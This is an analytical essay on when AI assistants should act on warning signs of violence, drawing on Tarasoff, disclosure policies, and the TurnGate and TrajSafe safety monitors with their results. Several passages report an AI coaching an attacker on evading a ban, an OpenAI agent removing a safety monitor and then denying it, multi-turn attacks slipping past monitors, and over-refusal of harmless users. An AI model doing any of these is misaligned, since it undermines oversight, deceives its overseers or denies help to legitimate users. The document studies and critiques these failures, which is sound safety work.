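The American Psychiatric Association and other groups argued that therapists can't predict violence reliably and tend to overpredict it. The Supreme Court of California accepted that prediction is difficult, but said the certainty required depends on what the prediction is used to justify. In an earlier case, it had required proof beyond a reasonable doubt before someone could be confined as a sex offender. A warning doesn't take away a patient's liberty, so a therapist can give one on weaker evidence. The judges called the risk of unnecessary warnings "a reasonable price to pay" for lives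 that might be saved.

Justice Mosk agreed with the result only because the therapists had allegedly predicted that Poddar would kill. He objected to holding therapists liable for dangers they failed to foresee, which he said would lead into "the wonderland of clairvoyance".

Most American states have since adopted some version of the rule. Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, counts 29 that require therapists to warn or protect and 17 that permit it. But therapists rarely lose in court. *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006* found 70 appellate cases between 1985 and 2006, only six of them verdicts for the people suing.

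Lior argues for a similar, narrow duty for AI companies. This might be easier to justify than the therapists' duty because companies have weaker confidentiality obligations. She discusses a lawsuit against Google over the death of Jonathan Gavalas, which alleges that the company's systems flagged his account 38 times in five weeks but that Google never restricted it. She also sees serious obstacles. Company reviewers may not be trained to predict violence, and many alarming conversations identify no victim. A broad duty could lead companies to monitor everyone or, if knowing about a danger makes them liable, to avoid looking at all. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) observes that American courts have not yet settled the matter.

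The comparison with therapists is useful for deciding when a company should warn somebody, but less useful for deciding what its assistant should say. Poddar's therapists hadn't helped him plan the killing, so the court needed a special relationship to explain why they had to act. An assistant that finds a class time for a stalker is helping him, so it has good reason to refuse even if it has no special duty to the person he is stalking.

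Poddar also said he was going to kill someone. The ruling doesn't require therapists to act on faint signs, and the man asking about the gym has given only faint signs. But the court's distinction between a warning and confinement supports early action if the response is mild.

### People who keep quiet

Justice Clark dissented in *Tarasoff* because he thought the duty to warn would cause more violence than it prevented. Patients who expected a therapist to report them might stay away or hide their worst thoughts, and so miss treatment that could have made them less dangerous. He also noted that many patients make threats but relatively few are ever violent, so most of the patients affected would be harmless.

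Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, tested Clark's prediction by comparing states that introduced these laws at different times and in different forms. Edwards found that mandatory duties to warn raised the homicide rate by about 5%. This effect is surprisingly large, because the rate covers all homicides and most killers probably would never have seen a therapist. Other changes in those states may explain part of it. Still, the finding makes it hard to assume that a duty to warn saves lives.

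The reason to expect concealment is more direct with suicide. Cheon and colleagues cite research showing that fear of coercive intervention can lead people to hide suicidal thoughts from clinicians, and they recommend sending such cases to crisis services instead of the police. Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), an article about the former financial analyst in Florida, raises the same worry about chatbot users who know that companies monitor what they write.

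All this evidence concerns people who fear the police, confinement or a breach of confidentiality. A slightly more careful answer gives people much less to fear, so fewer should hide things. But users can't easily tell which remarks will lead to a careful answer and which to a human reviewer, so some will say less to avoid both. A woman planning to leave a violent partner might not mention the violence, and the assistant would then give her worse advice.

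Self-censorship also makes forecasts less reliable, because the assistant then sees more bland questions about gyms and knows less about who is asking.

### Why early action may still be fair

Supporters of early action can reply that they are proposing precautions rather than verdicts. People often take precautions on statistical evidence, without proof in the particular case. Enoch and colleagues give the example of avoiding sandwiches from a deli with a questionable record, and they accept that some decisions about preventing harm may not raise the usual worry about statistical evidence.

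They can also point out that waiting is unfair to the man's former partner. He has a chance to explain himself, but she doesn't know the conversation is taking place, and she bears the risk if the assistant gives him the benefit of every doubt. She could be badly hurt if that trust is misplaced, whereas unnecessary caution would only take a minute of his time.

This is a good reply when the response is mild and easy to correct. It works less well for a refusal or a paused account that sets an honest user back a great deal. When only the user is at risk, the assistant needs some reason to think the user can't judge for himself before limiting him.

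The reply also assumes that each person rarely has to put up with such precautions, which isn't true of people whose work or circumstances keep triggering warning signs.

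## Whether the assistant should say what it suspects

An assistant that holds back because of warning signs also has to decide how much to tell the user about its suspicions. If the man asking about the gym knew that the assistant was worried, he could mention the box of belongings in his car. But if he were dangerous, he might learn which remark had made it suspicious and leave it out next time.

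### Four replies to the fourth message

In his fourth message, the man asks whether gyms tell callers who attends a class. Suppose the assistant is willing to say that gyms should keep this private, but not to discuss how strict their staff are in practice. It can handle the omission in four ways:

| Policy | What the assistant writes | What he learns |
|---|---|---|
| Change silently | "Gyms should keep their members' attendance private." | Nothing about its doubts |
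| State the limit | "Gyms should keep that private. I won't go into ways of finding out whether someone is there." | That part of the answer is missing |
| Name the concern gently | "Gyms should keep that private. I'd rather not help find out where she'll be, because it could frighten her. Is there something you need to sort out with her?" | What is missing and why |
| State the suspicion outright | "You said she'd regret leaving, and now you want to know where she'll be. I think you're planning to hurt her." | What it suspects, and which remark made it suspicious |

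All four replies withhold the same information, so for the moment they protect his former partner about equally well. The silent reply is attractive because it is close to what the assistant would tell anyone. It gets harder to keep up at the fifth message, when he asks for a time and the assistant has to either decline openly or invent an excuse.

The last reply is rude and inaccurate. On the invented odds used earlier, only about 1 in 100 of the men who get this far means harm, so an assistant that tells the man it thinks he is planning to hurt her overstates its own suspicion. To be accurate, it would also have to tell him that he is very probably harmless, and few people would find that reassuring.

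### What the companies' rules require

Newsroom America summarises honesty and transparency in OpenAI's revised Model Spec of October 2026 as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Leaving something out on purpose is something the model does, so if the man asks whether it held anything back, it shouldn't deny it. It's unclear from the summary whether the model has to tell him before he asks.

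Other parts of the Spec favour different policies. According to Mowshowitz, the new guidance on context tells the model to use what it knows about a user silently or naturally when it can. That is sensible for ordinary preferences, since a vegetarian doesn't need to hear why every recipe leaves out meat, and would approve if he knew. It is harder to justify when the model suspects a user, because he probably wouldn't approve if he knew what it was doing.

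One of the new examples comes much closer to naming the concern gently. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), a Japanese news report on the Model Spec revision, describes a user who once asked the model to stop him ordering sweets on impulse and now wants a lava cake. OpenAI counts simply placing the order as a violation because it ignores his earlier request, and it also counts a flat refusal as a violation because it gives that request too much weight. The model should ask whether he means this as an exception or would rather wait a little before deciding.

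The lava cake case is easier than the gym case because the user asked for the reminder himself, whereas nobody asked the model to watch for stalking. Still, the same form of reply works fairly well in the gym case, with the model referring to something the user said and letting him explain what he wants now.

Anthropic sets a clearer minimum by requiring Claude to say when it isn't fully helping, though it needn't say why. Whatever instructions a business gives when it builds a product on Claude, Claude should also tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look for help elsewhere. Claude therefore can't leave out part of an answer without saying so, but it can adopt a gentler tone without announcing it.

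The companies' models don't always meet these aims. In tests published on its alignment blog, OpenAI found that its later GPT-5 models complied with the Spec at rates in the mid-to-high 80s, with honesty and transparency among the areas that had improved. It noted that some improvement was expected because the Spec had changed since it trained the older models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that a week before the revision, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. An agent working on a computer is in a different position from an assistant answering a question about a gym, but users can't rely on a model that denies what it has done to explain why it held back.

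### Withholding a reason and pretending to help

If the assistant tells the man that it won't discuss how to find out who attends a class, he knows that it has refused, though not why. If it tells him that it searched for the timetable and found nothing, when it never looked, he believes something false and may spend the evening looking for a page he could have found in a minute.

Giving him the wrong time would be even worse. A harmless man would miss the person he had arranged to meet, and a dangerous one would turn up at an unpredictable time, perhaps as she was arriving alone. It would also weaken the only protection honest users have when they get a partial answer, which is that the part they get is true.

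A useful test is whether the user would be surprised to learn what the assistant had done. He wouldn't feel deceived if he found out it had chosen a kinder tone because he seemed upset, but he probably would if it had deliberately written him a poor letter to his former partner, hoping he wouldn't send it. Anthropic considers it dishonest to hand over a watered-down result while pretending otherwise.

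The silent reply in the table falls between these cases. "Gyms should keep their members' attendance private" is true and answers most of his question, but he may think the assistant has nothing more to tell him. In its October 2025 Spec, OpenAI (2025) defined a lie of omission as deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. By that definition the silent reply is probably acceptable, since it doesn't mislead him about how gyms work. It would be different if he had asked whether that was all the assistant could tell him and it had said yes.

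A true statement can also mislead. Suppose the man asks whether the assistant will report him. The 2025 Spec barred the model from enforcing the law or reporting people on its own initiative, so "no" would be true of the model. But OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) made clear that the company's reviewers might still report him, so a fair answer would mention them.

OpenAI's older Spec allowed a lie in one narrow situation. It ranked refusing above a lie of omission, and a lie of omission or commission above revealing confidential information. But a refusal can itself reveal the information. If the assistant refuses to say whether three named substances make a weapon only when they do, a user could find a combination that works by asking about different substances until the assistant refuses. The Spec therefore had the model reply as if it didn't know the substances could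 be used that way. Anthropic's rule that Claude should basically never lie or actively deceive anyone seems to rule this out, though Claude could protect the secret by declining all such questions, including those about harmless substances.

This justification applies to very few conversations. Refusing to look up a class time doesn't reveal it, so the assistant gains nothing by lying to the man.

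### ChatGPT's router

In 2025 OpenAI tried something close to the silent policy on a very large number of people. On 2 September it announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. The *router*, the part of the system that chooses the model, would do this whichever model the user had picked.

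Later that month, users who had chosen GPT-4o noticed that a different model was answering some of their messages. Many were paying for access to GPT-4o and were attached to its warm manner. They complained that the switch happened without a notice in the chat, that they couldn't turn it off, and that it could happen after a merely emotional message. Some felt OpenAI was treating adults like children.

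Nick Turley, then the head of ChatGPT, replied on social media that OpenAI was testing a new safety system. He said that it made a separate decision for each message, that the switch between models was temporary, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

OpenAI had announced the policy in advance, and a user who asked could find out whether it was affecting him. But he would only think to ask if he already suspected something. A user who hadn't read the announcement saw his companion's manner change in the middle of a conversation about something painful.

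OpenAI soon changed where it sent these messages. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes the system as of October. When a user had selected GPT-5 Auto or a model without extended reasoning, the router would send the conversation to GPT-5 Instant so that help came faster. The company's mental health advisers had guided the changes. In February 2026 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, the model that most of the complaints were about, from ChatGPT. ChatGPT has gone through several generations of models since October, and the routing details may well have changed with them. The same objection about notice applies to OpenAI's safety summaries.

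The episode shows that users notice when they are routed to a different model. People who talk to an assistant for hours a day know how it usually responds, and a company that relies on their not noticing a change will have to explain itself afterwards to people who are already angry. The episode doesn't settle whether routing was good for people in distress, because OpenAI believed the other models gave them better answers, and people can be better off with an answer they resent.

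A label on the reply, such as "another model answered this message because it touched on something sensitive", would have addressed the complaint about secrecy, but it wouldn't have satisfied users who wanted their chosen model back. Labelling the reply to every sad message might also feel like an accusation.

### The case for keeping quiet

The main worry about disclosing a suspicion is that it teaches people who intend harm what to leave out. If the assistant tells the man that his remark about regret made it cautious, he can open a new chat and start with the question about the gym. In the worst example so far, ChatGPT advised the Tumbler Ridge attacker on how to avoid a second ban, according to Mark Follman.

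But ChatGPT did much more than name a concern when it explained how the detection worked, which is useful only to someone who wants to get round it. Saying "It could frighten her" reveals very little about the assistant's methods, since any decent person might object for the same reason. An assistant can explain its reluctance without listing the phrases it reacts to, and if he asks for the list, it can say that it won't provide one.

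Coaching also matters less if the assistant gives only the help that fits the purpose he states, because a better story then doesn't help him reach her. Silence doesn't remove the problem, because a patient attacker can ask the same question in two chats, with and without the angry remark, and compare the answers.

Disclosure can also insult an honest user, and nearly all the men who send these messages are probably harmless. The first two policies avoid this almost entirely at message four. The gentle version reduces the insult by describing the effect on her rather than his character, but it can't remove it, because most people who are told "it could frighten her" can work out what the assistant is worried about.

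In a crisis, an assistant could do harm by disclosing its suspicions in the wrong way. A man who already believes that people are watching him may take "I'm concerned about what you've written" as confirmation, and a man who is furious may treat an accusation as another grievance. But if the assistant's behavior changes without explanation, that may frighten the first man just as much. With either man, the assistant should probably talk about what he is feeling and whether he is safe, and leave its assessment of him for later.

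Giving a written reason can also endanger some users. A woman planning to leave a violent partner may be typing on a device that he reads. If the assistant explains its caution by repeating what she said earlier, it puts the most revealing part of the conversation back on the screen. It would be safer to say what it won't help with, without explaining why, and give a helpline number, though she may not want even the number displayed.

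### The case for saying something

A user who knows what the assistant suspects can correct it if it is mistaken. In the tests by Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, explaining a harmless purpose worked much better than complaining. A real user who doesn't know what went wrong is more likely to complain than to explain. By naming its concern, the assistant shows the user which explanation would help.

The next benefit, which requires only the second policy, is that someone who knows part of an answer is missing can look for it elsewhere. Hiding the gap is worse when an honest user relies more on the answer. A doctor who needs to know the dangerous dose of a drug can ring a poisons service if she knows the answer leaves it out, but if she receives a vague paragraph that looks complete, she may treat a patient based on it.

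A dangerous user can also look elsewhere if the assistant tells him it has withheld something, which is an argument against disclosure. If he asked for a class time, disclosure makes little difference, because he will notice that he didn't get one. If he asked for a technical recipe, a silently incomplete answer might waste weeks of his effort, but it might also injure his neighbours or mislead a student who asked the same question for a good reason. If an answer is dangerous enough to make sabotage tempting, the assistant can refuse to give it.

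In the long run, the strongest reason for an assistant to say what it suspects may be to preserve trust in its other answers. If people learn that an assistant secretly gives worse answers to 1 user in 1,000, the other 999 have reason to doubt theirs too. A novelist who gets a thin reply about poisons can't tell whether the subject is obscure, the model is weak or the assistant suspects her, so she doesn't know whether she needs to explain herself. In its 2025 Spec, OpenAI warned that a lack of openness could make users sense a "hidden agenda" and feel subtly steered.

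### Seeing, correcting and deleting a stored suspicion

A safety summary can carry an assistant's doubt about a user beyond the conversation where it arose and into the next one, where he has no reason to defend himself. If ChatGPT stored a note that the man "is tracking his former partner", he would want to read it, dispute it and have it removed.

The revised Model Spec helps a little. 日本時事新聞 reports that it requires the model to distinguish what a user said from what it has inferred, and forbids unsupported claims about what the system has stored, deleted or forgotten. If he writes "forget I said that", ChatGPT shouldn't assure him that it has unless it has grounds to. If he asks whether there is a note about him and it can't tell, it should say so.

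OpenAI also promises that, for products such as ChatGPT, people will be able to know the important rules and reasons behind its models' behaviour, mainly through the Spec. The man can therefore learn that a rule exists, but not whether ChatGPT has applied it to him, which he would need to know to correct a mistake.

The ordinary memory settings don't settle the question either, because safety summaries are separate from ChatGPT's general memory. A user who clears his memories can't assume that he has also cleared a summary. OpenAI's public descriptions don't make clear whether he can see a summary or whom he would ask to change it. Its appeals process is for people whose accounts it has banned, so it doesn't cover someone who only gets guarded answers.

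Data protection law may give him more. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, including opinions. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a trainee accountant's exam answers were the trainee's personal data. A note linked to a user's account, saying that he may be a danger to someone, looks very similar. California's attorney general concluded in 2022 that consumers' right to see their data covers the inferences a business draws about them.

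Under the GDPR, people can also have inaccurate data corrected, though this works better for facts than for opinions. OpenAI should fix a note that he asked when the class ends if he never did. He can also object to a note that he seemed angry, but it may be an accurate record of a mistaken impression. This is a good reason to record his words separately from any inference, as the model should when it reasons under the Spec. He can then challenge "is tracking his former partner" as a guess presented as a fact.

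All of these rights have limits. A company can withhold a copy where disclosure would harm other people's rights, and might argue that showing a stalker the information it holds would endanger his victim. The right to deletion has exceptions too. The GDPR gives extra protection against decisions made entirely by machine, but only if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Closing an account might qualify, but giving a vague answer about a gym almost certainly wouldn't.

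A legal request for a copy of a safety summary can also take too long. A company normally has a month to answer, and can take two more in complicated cases, so the summary could affect several conversations and expire before the user receives a copy. A button in the settings for viewing and deleting summaries would help the user far more. There is little reason not to offer one for summaries about suicide and self-harm, where the user is the main person at risk. Summaries about harm to others are harder, because the people who most want to delete them will include some of the people they are meant to identify.

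### What would favour each policy

The best evidence would come from an experiment that randomly varied the wording of refusals while withholding the same information. Researchers would need to record how many honest users corrected a mistaken suspicion, how many people left, and what the rest asked for next. Existing studies of refusals measure some of this, but mostly with simulated users or imagined requests.

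Silence would be easier to justify if dangerous users who were given a reason went on to get help that those who weren't given one did not, and if honest users lost almost nothing by not knowing. Both conditions are most plausible when the assistant changes only its tone or emphasis. Silence would be harder to justify if people usually noticed the change anyway, as they did with the router.

Stating the limit without a reason would be best if giving reasons turned out to teach more people to evade the limit than it helped, or if honest users could easily find elsewhere what the assistant withheld. It also suits conversations that someone else may be reading, and requests so dangerous that no explanation would change the answer.

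The case for gently naming the concern depends on how many honest users respond by explaining themselves, and on whether the assistant can use the explanation without believing every liar. On present evidence, it seems the best of the four policies for the man at message four. A question about what he needs to sort out with her takes him a few seconds to answer, and his answer could lead to a better way of returning the box.

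The assistant would need much stronger grounds than the user has given to state its suspicion outright. Doing so would make sense if blunt confrontation were shown to deter people who had begun to plan something. The Australian experiments give some reason to think that warnings can, though those warnings described consequences and didn't accuse anyone. It also makes sense once the user has stated his intent. If he writes that he is going to shoot her, the assistant no longer has to guess, and it can repeat his words back to him and refuse.

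## Training a model or a monitor to step in at the right time

To make an assistant treat warning signs as intended, a developer can train the assistant itself or a separate monitor that blocks or steers its replies. Either way, the result depends heavily on what the training rewards, as two monitors from 2026 show. TurnGate learns to block one reply at the right moment, while TrajSafe learns to intervene a few times in conversations with a harmful aim and to leave other conversations alone.

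### The stopping problem behind TurnGate

Shen and colleagues trained TurnGate to find the harm-enabling turn, $t^*$, which is the first turn where the conversation and the drafted reply together would be enough to carry out the harm. TurnGate isn't given the user's goal. At each turn it reads the draft and either passes it or blocks it, and a block ends the conversation. This is a stopping problem because TurnGate has to pass or block each draft without access to later turns.

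Let $\eta$ be the turn at which the monitor blocks, with $\eta=\infty$ if it never does. Each conversation then earns one of five scores:

| Conversation | What the monitor does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Never blocks | $+u_{\text{ben}}$ |
| Harmless | Blocks at any turn (a false alarm) | $-c_{\text{fp}}$ |
| Harmful | Blocks exactly at $t^*$ | $+u_{\text{hit}}$ |
| Harmful | Blocks before $t^*$ | $-c_{\text{early}}(1-\phi)$ |
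| Harmful | Lets the reply at $t^*$ through (a miss) | $-c_{\text{miss}}$ |

The best monitor is the one with the highest average score. The term $\phi$ lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the penalty for blocking shortly before $t^*$. Shen and colleagues tried setting $\phi$ to 0, $\eta/t^*$ and $(\eta/t^*)^2$. If an attack would succeed at turn six ($t^* = 6$) and the monitor blocks at turn three ($\eta = 3$), the values of $\phi$ are 0, 0.5 and 0.25.

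For training, they split the score into a reward for each turn, so the monitor earns $u_{\text{ben}}$ every time it correctly passes a reply. The sizes of the costs then determine how sure it should be before it blocks. Let $q$ be the probability that the current reply is the harm-enabling one, and $c$ the penalty for blocking when it isn't. Counting only the current turn, blocking scores better when

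$$q>\frac{c+u_{\text{ben}}}{c+u_{\text{ben}}+u_{\text{hit}}+c_{\text{miss}}}.$$

If all four values are 1, the monitor should block above 50%. If the penalty for a miss is 5 and the other values stay at 1, it should block above 25%, so up to three in four of its blocks near that threshold will be premature or affect someone harmless. These values are illustrative, but a developer that raises the penalty for misses will get more premature blocks and more blocks of harmless people.

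### How TurnGate was trained

Training a monitor this way requires conversations in which somebody has marked the harm-enabling turn. Shen and colleagues generated them with a program that plays the attacker and adapts to the assistant's answers. They started with 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests in each of two subjects, chemistry and cybersecurity, and produced 20 conversations from each request, for a total of 8,000 harmful conversations and 8,000 matched benign ones.

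After every turn, a model judged whether the user had enough to carry out the harm, and the harmful conversations end at the first turn where it judged that they did. The team had a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, recheck that turn, and verified that the user did not yet have enough one turn earlier. The team describes the labels as estimates, because when a user has enough depends on what they already knew.

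The team started from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and trained it in two successive stages:

1. In supervised training, the model saw each conversation up to a given turn and learned the correct decision, pass or block. Decisions with a larger reward or penalty counted for more.
2. In reinforcement learning, it learned from the same kind of recorded conversations, but each decision also received credit or blame for what followed. A penalty kept it from drifting too far from the model that the supervised stage had produced.

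### Fewer misses but more early blocks

Shen and colleagues then tested TurnGate on conversations that grew out of requests it had never seen:

| Monitor | Harmless dialogues passed | Attacks blocked at the exact turn | Blocked too early | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5.2, prompted, reading messages and replies | 82.6% | 13.9% | 7.3% | 78.7% |
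| GPT-5.2, prompted, reading only the user's messages | 64.8% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 41.2% |
| TurnGate after supervised training | 84.0% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 37.9% |
| TurnGate after both stages | 83.4% | 41.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% |

Llama Guard, Meta's guardrail, almost never stepped in, even against attackers. TurnGate caught far more attackers than any other monitor in the table, while passing about as many harmless dialogues as the better prompted version of GPT-5.2. Three other monitors blocked a three-turn test conversation about the sociology of drug trafficking, each at a different turn, but TurnGate let it run to the end.

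The reinforcement learning stage cut misses by 20.2 percentage points, but exact blocks rose by only 7.1 points, while blocks that came too early rose by 13.1. The partial credit given to early blocks implies that the average one came 46% of the way to the harm-enabling turn, or around turn three of a six-turn attack. Shen and colleagues also used a score that gives early blocks partial credit to choose between versions of the monitor, so blocking too early counted less against a version.

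TurnGate was built to wait for the last safe moment, but it acted early against four attacks in ten. The early turns of these attacks are harmless by definition, and an honest user could send the same messages, though someone who favours growing caution might welcome the early action. TurnGate seems to be better at detecting a suspicious conversation than at detecting the point at which an answer becomes dangerous.

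Those results come from recorded conversations, in which the attacker can't respond to a block. When the attacker could start again from an earlier point, attacks on the protected assistant succeeded 26% of the time after one round of five attempts and just under 68% after five rounds. The other defences did worse, but a company can't rely on a monitor that judges each attempt separately if the attacker might keep trying. The company also needs to detect repeated attempts by the same person.

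TurnGate also lost accuracy on unfamiliar subjects. When trained only on chemistry, it missed 50.3% of the cybersecurity attacks, compared with 20.8% for a version trained on cybersecurity. When trained only on cybersecurity, it blocked 26.1% of harmless chemistry conversations, ten times as many as a version trained on chemistry. Nobody has tested it on conversations about breakups and gym timetables, which differ from chemistry much more than cybersecurity does.

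### HarmAmp, a test of help that builds up

TurnGate can only pass or block. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (Guo, Xu and Ritter, 2026) introduces TrajSafe, which is designed to choose among milder responses as well. It also introduces HarmAmp, a set of scenarios in which a user tries to get harmful help over several turns.

HarmAmp has 432 malicious and 446 benign scenarios. In each malicious scenario, the assistant had to add something that a web search wouldn't, the outcome had to be something usable rather than general information, and the task had to need at least three distinct steps. The team rewrote 242 of the malicious ones to meet these conditions, so the set shows what such misuse could look like but doesn't measure how common it is. In 63.7% of the plans, the user mainly lacks knowledge. In 23.1%, which are closer to the gym case, the user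 has facts about a particular target and wants help turning them into something he can act on. The rest involve doing harm on a larger scale.

A separate model plays the user. On the 132 malicious scenarios held back for testing, the same aim was far more likely to succeed over several messages than in one:

| Assistant | Harmful help when asked in one message | Harmful help over several messages |
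|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.85% | 86.36% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.76% | 42.42% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 14.39% |

Longer conversations give an assistant more chances to fail, but that explains only part of the gap. If Qwen3-4B had an independent 0.76% chance of failing at each of four replies, it would fail in about 3% of conversations, but it failed in 42%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same calculation gives about 34%. Something about spreading the request out makes these models more compliant. All three models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and the gap was smallest in absolute terms for the most carefully trained one.

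### Five families of response

TrajSafe reads the user's latest message before the assistant replies. It then either stays silent or adds a hidden instruction telling the assistant how to respond. Its twelve possible actions fall into five families:

| Family | What TrajSafe tells the assistant to do |
|---|---|
| Engage | Answer normally, perhaps with a safety note |
| Probe | Ask what the user means, what his role is or where the conversation is going |
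| Shape | Answer in more general terms, or give only the safe part |
| Divert | Suggest a safer goal, refer the user to a specialist, or refuse while offering related help |
| Hard refuse | Decline without offering an alternative |

Apart from the delay, this covers most of what supporters of mild early action ask for, including clarifying questions, safe completions and steering. The disadvantage of acting before the reply is that TrajSafe, unlike TurnGate, can't read the draft to check whether the assistant was about to say anything dangerous.

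Guo and colleagues first trained the monitor, a small Llama model, on examples from 100 scenarios. They replaced each intervention in these examples with one chosen at random, so that the monitor would learn to produce every kind. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on 250 malicious and 250 benign scenarios. At each turn, TrajSafe tried two different instructions, splitting the conversation into two branches that could each split again, for up to five turns. Comparing the branches shows how different interventions at the same point turn out. With Llama-3.1-8B as the assistant, the rate of harmful help was 9.85% with branching, compared with 20.45% with ordinary reinforcement learning.

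### What TrajSafe's reward teaches

Each finished conversation earns a reward

$$R=(1-\lambda)(1-h)+\lambda s.$$

Here $h$ is another model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how harmful the conversation was, and $s$ is a score for how often TrajSafe intervened. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5, so the two parts counted equally. In a benign conversation of $T$ turns with $n$ interventions, $s$ is 1 if $n=0$ and otherwise $0.3(T-n)/T$. In a malicious conversation, $s$ is 0 if TrajSafe never intervened, 1 if it intervened once or twice, and 0.3 lower for each further intervention, with a minimum of 0.

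For a conversation of five turns, this gives:

| User's aim | Interventions | $h$ | $s$ | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Benign | 1 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| Malicious | 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Malicious | 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| Malicious | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Malicious | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.45 |

The reward counts interventions but doesn't measure their severity. A mild question to a benign user lowers it from 1.00 to 0.62, the same as a flat refusal. Asking the man with the box whether his former partner knows he is coming would therefore lower the reward as much as refusing to talk to him. If the earlier argument for asking first is right, the penalty for the question should be much smaller. The reward also gives no credit for what a question reveals, unless the answer leads to a safer conversation.

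The last two rows show that TrajSafe gets a higher reward for intervening once and failing almost completely than for staying out of a malicious conversation that the assistant handled well by itself. This encourages it to intervene whenever it detects malice, whether or not the assistant needs help. The reward also doesn't depend on when TrajSafe intervenes, except through the final harm rating. TrajSafe has twelve actions, but its reward barely distinguishes between them. TurnGate has only one possible response, and its reward depends almost entirely on timing.

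The figures also imply how likely malice should be before TrajSafe intervenes. In a five-turn conversation, it loses 0.38 for one needless intervention and gains 0.9 for an intervention that lowers $h$ by 0.8 in a malicious conversation, so intervening is worthwhile on average when the probability of malice exceeds about 30%. But half the training scenarios were malicious. If only 1 conversation in 10,000 were malicious, the evidence that gave a 30% probability in training would give roughly 1 in 24,000. At that probability, even asking a question is hardly worthwhile under the earlier rule for early action. A developer would have to adjust TrajSafe considerably for ordinary use.

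A reward could depend on how much good interventions do as well as how many there are. *HRGuard* (2026), a safeguard against people who use an assistant to manipulate a partner or relative, suggests one way to measure that good. It counts how often the assistant helps the manipulator and, separately, how often the assistant gives protective support, such as helping someone recognise a risk, set boundaries or seek help. A monitor that blocked replies to both the manipulator and the person being manipulated would do well on the first measure and badly on the second.

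### How well TrajSafe worked

Despite these faults in the reward, TrajSafe did better than any of the alternatives that Guo and colleagues tested. With GPT-5-mini as the assistant, the main results were:

| Safeguard | Harmful help | Over-refusal | Harmless turns with an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.39% | 12.33% | None |
| Llama Guard 4, reading user messages | 9.09% | 34.93% | 11.21% |
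| GPT-oss-safeguard, reading user messages | 6.06% | 53.42% | 19.59% |
| GPT-oss-safeguard, reading messages and replies | 11.36% | 17.12% | 4.21% |
| Prompted monitor, untrained | 9.85% | 26.71% | 96.31% |
| TrajSafe before reinforcement learning | 5.30% | 18.49% | 19.45% |
| TrajSafe | 0.76% | 15.07% | 5.00% |

The assistant gave harmful help in 1 of 132 conversations, down from 19, and over-refused in 22 of 146, up from 18. The increase of four could easily be chance, though over-refusal also rose slightly with the other two assistants. The untrained monitor could choose from the same responses but intervened on nearly every harmless turn, so mild options aren't much use to a monitor that hasn't learned when not to intervene.

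The comparison put the guardrails at a disadvantage because they are general-purpose products, while TrajSafe was trained on scenarios from the same collections as the test. When a guardrail flagged something, the researchers added a warning to the assistant's instructions, which may help explain why the assistant then refused so many harmless users. TrajSafe also did better on AgentHarm, an unrelated set of malicious tasks, where it reduced Llama-3.1-8B's rate of harmful help from 73.08% to 15.38%, while GPT-oss-safeguard reduced it to 32.69%.

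TrajSafe's 5% intervention rate on harmless turns also looks less reassuring given that it intervened on about 13% of questions when the team tested the protected assistants on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam. This hardly affected the overall marks, but the losses were concentrated in law and medicine. In some cases TrajSafe treated an exam question about a patient as a real consultation, and the assistant recommended a specialist instead of answering. A doctor using the assistant for work could get the same response.

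In one conversation that Guo and colleagues describe, TrajSafe stops intervening as soon as the user's requests become acceptable. A parent asks how to install monitoring software on a 16-year-old's phone without the child knowing, and TrajSafe has the assistant refuse and suggest alternatives. The parent then asks about ordinary parental controls, and TrajSafe does not intervene. It intervenes again when the parent returns to secret monitoring, but not in the two turns about open discussion and consent. Guo and colleagues see this as evidence that TrajSafe responds to intent rather than keywords. This approach is kinder to the parent than refusing everything after the first turn. But supporters of growing caution would want the monitor to stay somewhat wary after the first request, and here it seems to have assessed each request mostly by its own wording. The example also provides little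 evidence about whether TrajSafe can intervene early, because the parent asked for secret surveillance in the opening message.

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users can't capture the variety of real adversaries, that they tested only text within single sessions, and that attackers may learn to evade TrajSafe.

### Missing what the assistant also misses

A monitor helps most when the assistant would otherwise have given a harmful answer. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) tested whether monitors catch those cases. It used 647 harmful requests, each written in three versions, from indirect to blunt, without changing what the user wanted. Google's Gemma-4-31B answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones.

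The monitors had the same weakness. When each was set to flag 1% of ordinary messages, Llama Guard 3 caught 26% of the indirect requests that Gemma refused but only 4% of those it answered. A newer guardrail, gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, caught 63% of the refused requests and 55% of the answered ones. Monitors that read Gemma's internal states did no better, because Gemma's internal measure of harm fell when the wording became softer. Combining monitors hardly helped when their combined false alarm rate was held at 1%.

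Karne tested single messages, but the finding matters for conversations because multi-turn attacks rely on messages that look harmless. It also suggests that having TurnGate read the draft reply was a good choice, since the reply may be explicit even when the question isn't.

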